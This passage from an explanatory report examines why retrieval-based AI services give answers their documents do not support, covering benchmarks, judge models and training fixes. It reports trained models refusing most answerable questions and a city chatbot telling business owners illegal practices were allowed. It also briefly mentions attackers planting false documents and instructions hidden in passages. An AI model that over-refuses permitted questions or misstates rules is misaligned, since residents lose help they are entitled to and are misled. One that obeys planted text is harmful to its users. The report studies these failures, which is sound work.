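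The proposed correction is better evidence because it counteracts the suspected cause. When a score built from the two measures passes a threshold, software strengthens the copying heads and weakens the feed-forward networks for that token. In pairwise comparisons judged by GPT-4o, this reduced hallucinations to some extent. But a correction can help without reversing the original cause. The score also leaves much unexplained. Given one hallucinated and one supported answer from the main test set, it ranks them correctly 73–82% of the time, depending on the model and the version of the score, compared with 50% by chance.

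Later work also casts doubt on fixed roles for individual heads. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by Li and others that heads favouring the context can switch to favouring memory, and the reverse, when the conflict between the two changes only slightly. The combined effect of several interventions is also not simply the sum of their separate effects. ReDeEP is therefore best read as describing a tendency in small Llama models. Strengthening heads chosen using questions about fees might not help with questions about opening hours.

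### How models misread the right passage

A model can also go wrong when it has no memory of the fact. The council's search might return the fee notice along with four other passages on visitors' permits, business permits, fines and last year's consultation. The fee notice contains the answer, but the extra passages make it easier for the model to miss.

In 2023, Nelson Liu and others reported that models used a document best when it was near the beginning or end of a long input and worst when it was in the middle. Those models are now several generations old. Newer models scored almost perfectly in Jeripity Venkata's test, but that doesn't show that the problem has gone, because the test's one-sentence contexts were too short to measure the effect of position. An operator can check its own model by placing the fee notice first, third and last among the same five passages and comparing the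 answers.

Wu and colleagues tested two models from 2024 by adding four passages on similar subjects to the one that held the answer. Claude Opus's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 84.3%, and GPT-4o's from 94.1% to 92.2%. On questions Claude Opus could not answer without the passage, its share of remembered answers rose from 4.2% to 6.7%, while its share of answers that matched neither the passage nor its memory rose from 5.7% to 15.5%. This suggests confusion more than a return to memory. Some of the answers that matched neither may have come from the added passages, though the counts don't show how many. For the council, an answer taken from the wrong passage would mean quoting the price of a business permit to a resident.

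Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study by Cheng and others in which adding a passage, even an irrelevant one, made models abandon a correct answer they had given from memory in more than 60% of cases. In a restricted service, abandoning a remembered answer does no harm, but the result shows that irrelevant text can affect what the model answers. Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that the right one is among them, but also gives the model more text to confuse it with.

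A model can also misread its sources by joining two passages that don't belong together. Suppose one passage says that a resident's permit costs 40 pounds a year and another says that holders of business permits may pay monthly. The model might answer, "A resident's permit costs 40 pounds, which you can pay monthly." Each half of the answer draws on a passage, but no passage says that residents can pay monthly. A reader who checks the answer by looking for "40 pounds" and "monthly" will find both and may miss the error.

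A model can easily overlook dates in the same way. One question in FaithEval asks whether carpooling or public transport had more commuters in Dallas in 2009, but the context gives both figures only for 2015. A faithful model should answer "unknown", though it would be easy to compare the 2015 figures instead. *Thomson* (2026) describes a variant in which the context gives a 2009 figure for people driving alone and a 2015 figure for carpooling, so a careless answer would compare different years. In the council's case, a resident might ask about next year's fee and get this year's.

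Ming and colleagues built 2,400 unanswerable cases by having a language model remove only the detail that answered the question from each passage. They instructed the models they tested to answer "unknown" if the information was missing. Every model scored 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points lower than on the original passages. One of Microsoft's Phi-3 models answered 75.8% of the original questions correctly but recognised only 7.4% of the edited ones as unanswerable. The models should notice that the edited passages lack sufficient context, but many passages still contain something close to an answer, such as the right figure for the wrong year. The published scores cover missing details of all kinds, so they don't show how often a missing date caused the error.

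### Which parts of an answer lose their evidence

A single score for a whole answer can hide where an error entered. "What does a permit cost, and may I pay monthly?" contains two questions, and a model might take the price from a notice but invent the instalment plan. Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) split questions into such parts, called facets, and searched for passages on each one in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*. This produced 11,007 facets from 1,500 medical questions and 24,039 from 3,000 questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia.

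Three models (GPT-4o mini, Llama-3-8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each facet in three ways: from the passages only, from the passages with outside knowledge allowed, and with no passages. Each facet gets a label based on how the answers compare and whether the search found relevant text. The label is "helpful" if the model fails without passages but succeeds with the passages only, and "robust" if all three answers are right and agree. It is "overridden" if the search found relevant text but the passages-only answer fails while one of the others succeeds, and "evidence failure" if the search found nothing relevant.

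Overridden evidence made up 28.4% of the medical facets and 42.3% of the Wikipedia ones, while evidence failure made up 7.0% and 5.8%. Elchafei and colleagues conclude that the main problem is in how models use passages, not in the search, but the labels don't support so firm a conclusion. All three models received passages from the same search, yet the rate of evidence failure on the medical questions was 20.6% for Gemini and 0.2% for GPT-4o mini. If the evidence failure label depended only on the search, the two rates would be the same, so it must partly reflect what the model did.

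The label "Overridden" is also too broad, because it covers both models that ignored good evidence and models that rightly declined to go beyond weak evidence. In the paper's worked example, one facet is whether the American football player Billy Vessels won the Heisman Trophy. The model declined to answer when restricted to the passages, but correctly said yes when allowed to use its own knowledge. The paper's explanation for the label is that the passages did not fully support the answer. For the council, that refusal would be the right reply, and nothing was overridden.

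The differences between facet types are still useful, especially those that appear in both sets. Comparison facets were the least stable in both. They had the highest rate of answers that the retrieved text contradicted or failed to support, about 9%, and all three ways of answering agreed on the right answer in only about 7% of them. Results for date and yes-or-no questions were less consistent. These questions had the highest rates of evidence failure in the medical set, about 44% each, but the lowest in the Wikipedia set, at 9.9% and 6.0%, so their failure rates depend a lot on the documents.

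As the Wikipedia questions got harder, the rate of evidence failure stayed near 6%, but the share of facets in which passages turned a wrong answer into a right one fell from about half to about 35%. The search still found text on the subject, but that text helped the models less often. This suggests that the council should test comparisons, such as whether a resident's permit is cheaper than a season ticket, separately from simple requests for a price.

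### Accurate reports of the wrong passage

Suppose the council left last year's notice in the corpus, and the search returns that one instead of the current one. The model reads "30 pounds" and repeats it. The resident sees the same wrong figure as when the model relied on its memory, but this time the retrieved notice fully supports the answer, and the error lies in the search or the corpus. Someone has to look at what the model received to tell the two cases apart.

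| Passages in the context | Answer | Where the error arose | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current notice only | "30 pounds" | The model used its memory | The instructions, the model or the checking of answers |
| Old notice only | "30 pounds" | The corpus or the search | Remove the old notice, or make the search prefer current documents |
| Both notices | "30 pounds" | The corpus kept both, and the model did not report the conflict | Remove or date the old notice, and tell the model to report conflicts |

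If the service keeps no record of the passages, staff can put the current notice into the context by hand and ask again. If the model then answers 40 pounds, the error probably came from the search or the corpus. If it answers 30 pounds again, the error probably came from the model.

Making a model more faithful to its passages doesn't help when an old notice lists last year's fee. The models that followed false sentences almost without exception under a strict instruction would repeat that fee just as reliably. Checking the answer against the passages won't catch the error, just as it wouldn't catch the misprinted closing time. An attacker who plants a false document also benefits from this faithfulness.

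Letting the model overrule doubtful passages would reduce one error but increase the other. Wu and colleagues tried a correction that compares the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document and keeps the answer whose confidence ranks higher. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4% because it rejected more false passages, but it also became about four times as likely to keep a wrong remembered answer when the passage was right. The correction would not help the council even where the old notice is the problem, because the old fee is also in the model's memory.

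When the search returns both notices, the model can detect the conflict, but it may favor the old notice because that one matches its remembered facts. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier studies in which models given conflicting passages preferred the one that agreed with their remembered facts. FaithEval includes 1,500 questions whose documents contradict each other, with an instruction to answer "conflict", and performance varied widely between families of models. If neither notice has a date, even a model that always reports the conflict can't determine which fee applies, so someone at the council has to date the notices or withdraw the old one.

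## How often current systems go beyond their documents

Published figures for how often a model gives answers that its documents don't support vary widely, even for the same model. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed 31% of the tasks in FACTS Grounding, but it hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries on a leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software and tools for detecting hallucinations. The two tests differ in their documents, the kinds of answer they require and what they count as a failure.

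### Long answers from a single document

FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, 2024) contains 1,719 tasks, each with a web document of up to 32,000 tokens. The documents cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law, and the requests call for answers, summaries or rewritten text. The writers avoided requests that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or creative writing. In one task, the model only has to report what the First Circuit concluded, using a document that compares court rulings on medical marijuana. In another, it must identify the famous economists a text mentions and give an explanation in exactly three bullet points under each heading. If the text mentions an economist only in passing, three bullet points are hard to fill without outside facts.

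For version 2 of the test, released in December 2025, Cheng and colleagues use two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Each judge passes an answer only if every claim in it is supported by the prompt or needs no support. The judges also disqualify evasive answers. The score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

The table gives results for nine of the fifteen models. The margins are 95% confidence intervals. The memory column comes from a separate FACTS test in which models answer short factual questions without documents or search. The last column averages all four FACTS tests, which also cover images and web search.

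| Model | Grounding | Memory | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 ± 2.0 | 63.2 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 ± 2.1 | 30.7 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 ± 2.1 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 ± 2.1 | 76.4 | 68.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 ± 3.3 | 30.6 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 ± 2.3 | 16.0 | 45.9 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 ± 2.3 | 58.6 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 ± 2.3 | 43.2 | 49.4 |
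| o3 | 36.2 ± 2.2 | 57.1 | 52.0 |

Only the grounding column matters to the council, and the average can mislead. OpenAI's o3 ranked fifth of fifteen on the average but second from last on grounding. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average because of its strong recall and search, but on grounding it did no better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model with much less knowledge. Newer models were not reliably better either, since GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5.

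By March 2026 the best grounding score on Kaggle, the Google-owned site that hosts the leaderboard, had risen slightly to 76.17, achieved by GPT-5.2. The Aggregate Digest's newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reports this score and also lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 67.71, but the Gemini figure is an average of the four tests, so the two can't be compared. GPT-5.2's score also can't be compared with the 83.6% that the best model scored in December 2024, because version 1 used different judges and a different judging prompt.

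Google built the test, and Google models took three of the top four places in the grounding column. One of the two judges is also a Google model. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that models tend to favour their own output, so they use judges from different companies, but both companies have models on the leaderboard. Version 1 also used an Anthropic model as a judge. According to Google DeepMind (2025), Kaggle keeps part of the tasks private and runs the tests itself, which makes it harder for any developer to train a model on the answers.

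FACTS Grounding doesn't test whether a model finds the right document or declines to answer when the documents don't contain the answer, and the council's service has to do both. The test supplies the right document with each request, and that document always contains the answer. A model that invents a pensioner discount whenever the notices omit one could therefore still score well.

Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, a test from the consultancy AIMultiple, covers part of that gap. Its 204 questions are each about a metric missing from the long document in the context. In results updated in August 2026, GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence in 98.1% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 81.4%. With so few questions, the last figure could be off by about five points either way. The questions also cover only one kind of missing fact. A metric that appears nowhere in a document is probably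 easier to recognise as missing than a discount for pensioners in a passage that lists discounts for other groups.

### Summaries, and the success of small models

Vectara uses a simpler test, in which software gives a model one article at a time and a prompt for a short, factual summary. The prompt includes instructions to use only the passage and "Do not infer." A second program then compares the summary with the article. Vectara launched the current version in late 2025 with 7,731 articles, up from about 1,000. Slightly more than half are difficult texts, such as the reference manual for a processor, and the longest articles are 32,000 tokens.

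Vectara checks the summaries with its own detector, HHEM, a classifier trained only to judge whether one text supports another. HHEM gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and Vectara counts a summary as hallucinated if it scores below 0.5. The published rate is the share of summaries counted as hallucinated, so a summary with one invented detail counts the same as one with five.

The hallucination rate excludes articles that a model declines to summarise. Vectara publishes the share of articles each model summarised, and its launch charts included only models that summarised at least 95%. But a model could decline 5% of the articles and hallucinate in 5% of the rest. If it had summarised them all, its rate could have been anywhere from 4.75%, if none of the extra summaries contained hallucinations, to 9.75%, if all of them did.

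When the leaderboard launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smallest models, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. According to second-hand reports, by October 2026 the leaderboard showed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 8.7% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 9.9%. If these figures are right, the strongest models have improved on their predecessors but, by this measure, still hallucinate more than twice as often as Flash-Lite did a year earlier.

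Intel's *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?*, which Vectara first published, had already used the low rate of an Intel model with seven billion weights to argue that size does not determine how often a model hallucinates. But a model may get a low rate on this leaderboard by copying sentences from the article, which is safe and takes little ability. A stronger model is more likely to rephrase, connect facts or explain a term, and each of these can add something that isn't in the article. Vectara remarks that several of the models with rates above 10% are "thinking" models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This fits the idea that stronger models add more because they copy less, but nobody has tested it by, for example, comparing models that copy to the same degree.

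The FACTS results also suggest that the task matters. FACTS requests call for full answers, so vague ones fail, and the larger model of a pair usually scores higher. GPT-5 scored 11 points above GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 scored 12 above Grok 4 Fast, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4 above Gemini 2.5 Flash. A council that only wants short summaries of its notices could reasonably try a small model, but one that wants answers to questions such as "Which permit is cheapest for a carer who visits twice a week?" has less reason to trust Vectara's ranking.

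Other rankings differ from Vectara's. The University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* tested 37 Chinese and American models in Chinese and ranked two versions of GPT-5 first. Its ranking combines false statements about the world with departures from a given context, so a model that recalls facts accurately has an advantage it wouldn't have in Vectara's test.

Vectara has a commercial interest in the results. It sells the detector that defines the rate, along with a program that corrects hallucinations, and it ends its announcement of the new leaderboard by offering both. High rates for famous models help advertise these products. The articles are private, which keeps developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the summaries the detector rejected were really wrong. This doesn't show that the figures are biased, and Vectara describes its method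 more openly than many vendors do, but the accuracy of the rates depends on the accuracy of the detector.

### How far the judges agree with people

Cheng and colleagues tested their judge models on 320 answers that people had labelled. Precision, recall and accuracy are enough to work out how many answers each judge got right.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported answers the judge passed (of 252) | 210 | 183 |
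| Supported answers the judge rejected | 42 | 69 |
| Unsupported answers the judge rejected (of 68) | 33 | 46 |
| Unsupported answers the judge passed | 35 | 22 |

As a judge, Gemini missed half of the unsupported answers. GPT-5 caught two thirds of them, but it also rejected more than a quarter of the supported ones, so most of its rejections were wrong by the human labels. A judge that passed every answer would agree with people 79% of the time, more often than Gemini (76%) or GPT-5 (72%). For this reason, Cheng and colleagues chose their judges by macro-F1, a score that weights success on supported and unsupported answers equally. Gemini and GPT-5 both scored about 65 out of 100, the best results among the combinations of judge and prompt they tried.

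Because the judges make such errors, nobody can convert a FACTS score into a hallucination rate by simple arithmetic. The 31% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers that failed include answers with unsupported claims, evasive answers and good answers that a judge wrongly rejected. If the judges made mistakes at the same rates on every model's answers, a model whose answers people would all call supported would score only about 78, and one with an unsupported claim in every answer would still score about 42. GPT-5.2's 76 would then be close to the maximum. But o3 scored 36, below the minimum of 42. Evasive answers may explain part of that, or the judges may recognise o3's errors more easily than those in the sample.

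Classifiers like Vectara's also misjudge summaries. FaithBench is a collection of difficult cases, made up of summaries by ten models that people annotated for hallucinations. The best detector reached a balanced accuracy of 58% on it, where guessing would give 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries a detector recognises and the share of sound ones it accepts. Detectors do better on an ordinary mix of summaries, where many errors are obvious. But when two leading models differ by a point or two, the difference may lie mostly in the difficult cases.

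Sampling error is the smaller problem for Vectara's results. With more than 7,000 summaries, a rate near 10% has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points either way. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap as large as the one between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. But the detector could be reacting to a difference in style, and testing more articles wouldn't correct for this.

FaithJudge, a later method that Vectara also supports, tries to improve a judge model by giving it examples of hallucinations. People first mark the hallucinations in several models' summaries of an article. The judge is then given those marked summaries when it assesses a new summary of the same article, to help it find similar mistakes. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) charts the judge's performance as the number of examples grows. It flags the result for ten examples because the judge's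 input then includes the human annotations for the summary it is assessing. That result therefore doesn't show how well the method would work on a new summary.

By this method, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a hallucination rate of 6.3%, GPT-4.1 11.9%, GPT-4o 15.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 16.1%. All of these models are from 2024 or 2025, so the rates are useful mainly for comparing them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 6.7%, was no better than the smaller Flash, and a Mistral model with 24 billion weights did slightly better than a Qwen model with 72 billion.

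FaithJudge partly addresses an objection that Vectara itself has raised against judge models. Vectara argues that when one language model assesses another, the result can be an "echo chamber" in which both make the same mistake. Human annotations give the judge an outside source of correction, but people have to annotate summaries of each article first. The council could do this for a fixed set of test questions, but not for every question a resident might ask.

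### Inferences that do no harm

Some of the disagreement between judges and people comes from how a supported answer is defined, not from carelessness. Suppose a notice says that permits last one year and that a resident's permit starts on 1 April 2026, and a model answers that the permit expires on 31 March 2027. That date follows from the notice but isn't stated in it. The AIS standard would allow the answer, Vectara's prompt forbids it, and the detector may or may not flag it.

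FaithBench gave its annotators two labels for cases between a faithful statement and a clear error. They could call an addition "benign" if the source didn't support it but a reader would have no reason to mind it, and "questionable" if they couldn't decide whether it was faithful or an error. For example, if an article mentions Paris without saying where it is, a summary that adds that Paris is in France would probably be "benign". A leaderboard that classifies every summary as either hallucinated or not has to count such cases one way or the other, and the choice can change a model's hallucination rate by more than the gap between it and the next-ranked model.

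FACTS exempts claims that need no support, but the judge model has to decide which claims those are. Which claims the council should exempt probably depends on the subject. An explanation that "annual" means "once a year" is harmless. "You should receive the permit within a few days" may sound just as ordinary, but a resident whose old permit expires tomorrow could rely on it and be fined.

### Errors per claim and errors per answer

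FACTS and Vectara score each answer as a whole. Developers who report faithfulness score individual claims, which makes the same performance look much better. If each claim is supported with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* claims in an answer are supported is *p*ⁿ. For ten claims, each supported 98% of the time, that chance is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one answer in five contains an unsupported claim.

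| Claims in the answer | Clean answers if 98% of claims have support | Clean answers if 99.5% of claims have support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 30 | 55% | 86% |

Claims in the same answer tend to be wrong together. If the search returns the wrong document, such as the notice for business permits, several claims in the answer will probably be wrong. If each answer makes ten claims and 2% of all claims are unsupported, the share of answers with no unsupported claims can be anything from 80%, if no answer contains more than one, to 98%, if the unsupported claims fill entire answers. Readers can't work out this share if a developer publishes only the rate per claim.

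Longer summaries also tend to have higher hallucination rates, because each added claim may be unsupported. If GPT-6 Astra's summaries contained ten independent claims each, a rate of 8.7% per summary would mean that about 99.1% of its claims had support. A model that wrote five equally reliable claims per summary would have a rate of about 4.5% and rank far above it. Vectara publishes the average length of each model's summaries, which is worth checking when comparing models. Residents asking about parking fees mostly need answers with one or two claims, so the council can reduce its rate per answer considerably by having the model stop after giving the fee.

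### Tests of legal research tools

Benchmarks test a model with the right document already in place. A deployed service also has to find that document, and its users don't choose their questions to suit the service. The best-known independent test of such services is *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of legal research tools by Varun Magesh and others, most of them at Stanford University. It appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in a law journal in 2025.

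The researchers tested three products that search a legal publisher's own database before answering: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They also tested GPT-4 without any documents. They publicly registered all 202 queries before the test, so they couldn't later drop questions that made a product look too good or too bad. Some queries were ordinary research questions or simple requests for a fact about a case. Others depended on a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, and some contained a false premise, to see whether the product would correct it.

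People graded each answer on its correctness and citations. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was wrong, or if it cited a source that didn't support its claim. Refusals and answers without supporting citations counted as incomplete. By this definition, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the queries, Westlaw on 33% and GPT-4 on 43%. Lexis+ AI gave accurate and supported answers to 65% of the queries, the highest share, compared with 42% for Westlaw. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the queries, which accounts for much of its low hallucination rate.

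Two of the errors show how broad the definition is. When asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in the case that legalised same-sex marriage across the United States, Ask Practical Law AI gave reasons, although she had voted with the majority. That is a hallucination in the sense used here. Lexis+ AI presented a standard for abortion restrictions as current law after the Supreme Court had overruled it. Old judgments contain that standard, so the search results may have fully supported the answer, just as last year's fee notice would support an answer taken from it.

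The vendors objected. Thomson Reuters did not at first give the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, and it complained when the first version of the paper tested Ask Practical Law AI, which it had designed for a narrower purpose. It then provided access, and the higher rate for Westlaw comes from the revised version. The company replied that the tool was accurate about 90% of the time in its own tests, which used questions like those its customers ask. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free" linked citations, and it pointed out that this promise concerned the links. A link can lead to a real case that does not support the sentence citing it.

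Thomson Reuters' objection to the questions is reasonable, because Magesh and others chose many that they expected to be difficult. The 33% rate is therefore not what a lawyer would see on an average day. But the company's 90% accuracy figure came from an internal test whose questions and grading outsiders couldn't inspect, and it still means that one answer in ten was inaccurate. The products have changed since 2024, so the rates describe versions that lawyers no longer use.

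In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published a comparison of three other legal research products and ChatGPT on about 200 questions. All four scored between 74% and 78% overall, and lawyers working without AI scored 69%. The scores combine accuracy with the quality of the sources and the usefulness of the answer, so they aren't hallucination rates. The comparison didn't include LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, so it doesn't show whether the products in the Stanford test have improved.

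### Government chatbots

Public services come closest to the council's case. GOV.UK Chat is an experimental service that uses the pages of the British government's website to answer questions. After a first pilot with about 1,000 invited users, the Government Digital Service reported in January 2024 that nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. It also found a few hallucinations, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions, and concluded that the answers weren't accurate enough for a site people rely on for official information.

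Users' ratings are a poor guide to whether the documents support an answer, because a resident who asks about a fee usually doesn't know the right figure. The Digital Service also noticed that some users played down the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. An unsupported sentence can therefore do more harm on a council's website than in a general chatbot, where people may expect to have to check. In November 2024 the government began a larger trial, open to up to 15,000 business users and limited to questions about business rules and support. Narrowing the subject reduces the number of questions for which the site has no answer, but it doesn't change how the model responds to them.

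New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners. The chatbot drew on more than 2,000 of the city's own web pages. In March 2024, Colin Lecher of the news site The Markup reported that it had told users that three practices illegal in New York were allowed: landlords turning away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, employers taking a share of their workers' tips, and shops refusing cash.

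Lecher's report doesn't give an error rate, because he was looking for errors rather than testing a sample of questions. No one outside the city could tell whether the errors came from the pages, the search or the model. The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened the warnings on the page, and Mayor Eric Adams defended it as a pilot that would improve. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that the city would shut it down, citing its cost and limited usefulness.

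## Prompting, training and decoding that favour the documents

An operator whose service gives unsupported answers can try to make the model follow the passages more closely. In the formula for the next token, prompting changes the instructions s and training changes the weights θ. Decoding methods adjust the probabilities just before the software picks a token, without changing s or θ.

### Instructions and attributed questions

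Rewording the prompt takes almost no effort and works even with closed models. In Jeripity Venkata's 2026 test, a plain instruction to answer only from the document made five recent models follow a false sentence almost every time. Longer passages that contradict famous facts are a harder test, and Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built one, called ConFiQA, in *Context-DPO*. They took facts about the subjects of popular Wikipedia pages, had GPT-4 write a description containing each fact, and then replaced the answer with another of the same type. One passage describes the English footballer Bobby Moore as American and names Željko Komšić as president of the United States. Asked who heads the state of which Moore is a citizen, a model that follows the passage would answer Komšić rather than Charles III, the answer it learned in training.

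They compared an ordinary prompt with alternatives that Zhou and others proposed in 2023. An *attributed* prompt ties the question to its source, as in "What does a permit cost, according to the given text?" An *opinion* prompt presents the passage as the words of an invented speaker and asks for the answer in that speaker's opinion. Both replace a question about the world, which the model may answer from memory, with a question about a particular text. The table gives the share of answers that followed the altered passage when only one fact was involved.

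| Model | Ordinary prompt | Attributed prompt | Opinion prompt plus instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5% | 72.0% | 77.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 44.4% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0% | 38.3% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8% | 25.7% | 32.7% |

The alternative prompts helped three models and hurt Llama-3-8B. Under the opinion prompt, Llama-3-8B gave the remembered answer less often (30% of cases instead of 44%), but the share of its replies that gave neither answer rose from 20% to 37%. On altered passages from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the same prompts raised Llama-3-8B's score from 61% to 86–87%, though this count was looser and accepted replies containing both answers. A wording that works for one model and one set of documents may fail for another, so the council would have to test prompts on its own model and documents.

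With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o followed only 12.1% of the altered passages, far fewer than the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Bi and colleagues suggest that models become less faithful to their context as they become more advanced. However, Jeripity Venkata found that much newer models followed most of the false sentences even without the restriction, which is evidence against a steady decline in faithfulness. Models may resist ConFiQA's false claims more because they appear among accurate details about famous subjects.

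Giving a model permission to abstain is harder to get right. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, gave models five retrieved documents per question, two worked examples and a prompt that allowed refusal. One of their test sets, ASQA, had 610 questions that the documents answered at least in part and 338 that they didn't. The published scores imply that Llama-3-8B answered only 13 of the 610 and 1 of the 338, while Qwen-2.5-7B, given much the same prompt, answered 594 of the 610 but also 279 of the 338. Newer open models can still refuse too often, as OLMo did in the tests by Huq and colleagues.

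### Training on pairs of answers

Further training can make a model's behaviour depend less on the wording of the prompt. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusts the weights to widen the gap between their probabilities. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, training minimises

−log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

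Here π is the probability under the weights being adjusted and π₀ the probability under the original weights. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far training can move the model from its original behaviour. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the formula gives log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose x contains the council's notice and a question about the fee. Training raises the probability of "40 pounds" from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowers that of "30 pounds" from 0.5 to 0.1. With β at 1, the term in square brackets is then log 2 + log 5, or about 2.3, and the result falls to about 0.10.

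Context-DPO trains models to prefer answers that reason from the altered passage over answers that reason from the real facts. After this training, the share of single-fact answers that followed the passage rose to 92% for Llama-2-7B, 79% for Mistral-7B, 74% for Qwen2-7B and 70% for Llama-3-8B. All four did better than with any of the prompts, but Llama-3-8B still gave the remembered answer 13% of the time. On the altered Natural Questions passages, which came from outside the training data, 89% to 98% of answers contained the passage's version, so the models had learned more than ConFiQA's format.

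Bi and colleagues checked whether training had damaged the models by testing them without passages on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions. The largest drop was 2.2 points, and some scores rose. TruthfulQA covers only a small part of a model's general ability, but the results suggest that the models retained their knowledge and that training mainly changed whether they used it or the passages when both were available.

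Ordinary fine-tuning, which uses only the faithful answers, barely changed the ConFiQA results. Llama-3-8B, for example, went from 35.8% to 36.9%. Bi and colleagues conclude that the training works because it compares the faithful answer with a rejected one. But Song and colleagues found a much smaller difference between fine-tuning and DPO. On a combined score for correctness, refusals and citations, the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B got 66.5 on ASQA and the DPO version got 69.2. Fine-tuning's poor result on ConFiQA may therefore be partly due to how Bi and colleagues ran it.

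### Training to refuse

Context-DPO doesn't train a model to handle the question about pensioners, because every passage in its training data contains an answer. Song and colleagues' method, *Trust-Align*, includes documents that don't. They combined about 10,000 questions with relevant and merely similar documents to make about 70,000 prompts. A fine-tuned Llama-2-7B answered these, and about 41,000 of its answers had faults, such as inaccurate claims, bad citations, unwarranted answers or unwarranted refusals. The worst became the rejected answers in 19,000 pairs. The preferred answer was either a refusal or a cited answer that GPT-4 had put together from claims known to be correct. Training thus rewards refusal when the documents don't contain an answer, much as confidence targets would reward it in tests.

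The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave an answer, calculated from the published scores. FRONT is a rival training method for improving citations. ASQA consists of ambiguous factual questions, QAMPARI of questions with several answers, and ELI5 of requests for explanations.

| Test set | Answerable: prompt only | Answerable: FRONT | Answerable: Trust-Align | Documents silent: prompt only | Documents silent: FRONT | Documents silent: Trust-Align |
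|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 2% | 100% | 68% | 0% | 98% | 35% |
| QAMPARI | 8% | 100% | 50% | 2% | 100% | 11% |
| ELI5 | 0% | 100% | 35% | 0% | 99% | 10% |

Only Trust-Align made the model treat answerable and unanswerable questions very differently, but the model also refused half of the answerable questions in QAMPARI and almost two thirds of those in ELI5. Some of these refusals may be reasonable, because a question counted as answerable if the documents supported even one of the expected claims. Still, a resident who asks such a model how to renew a permit would often get no answer.

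The balance also depends on the model and the questions. On ASQA, the smaller Llama-3.2-3B answered 89% of the answerable questions after Trust-Align, but also 58% of the unanswerable ones. On ExpertQA, which was not used in the training, it answered only 7% of all questions. About 31% were answerable, again inferred from the scores, so it refused at least three quarters of the questions it should have answered. A council that bought a model trained this way would need to measure both kinds of error on its own documents.

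In another run, Song and colleagues removed the unanswerable questions from the training data. Llama-3-8B then answered every question in ASQA, including all 338 that the documents didn't cover.

That result suggests a risk in training sets that contain only conflicts between passages and memory. The largest of these is Faithfulness-QA, a set of 99,094 examples that Ju and colleagues produced automatically. Their software found the answer in a passage, checked that it was a name, date or number of one of eight types, and replaced it with another of the same type from a bank of 76,953. After the swap, only the passage can supply the right answer. The software discarded 43% of the source questions, mostly because it didn't recognise the answer as one of the eight types. Those types don't include sums of money, so it would probably have discarded a question about a permit fee.

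An automatic check of 200 examples found no faults, but all 200 came from one of the two source collections. A printed example from the other collection asks which island group uses the rufiyaa. The answer marked as faithful is Sri Lanka, but the passage quoted beside it still says the Maldives. Training on such an example would reward the model for contradicting its passage. Ju and colleagues did not train a model on the data, so any benefit is unmeasured. An operator using the data would have to add passages that lack the answer, or risk a model that answers even when its passage doesn't contain one. The data also wouldn't teach a model to ignore instructions hidden in a passage, which takes separate training.

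### Removing the memory

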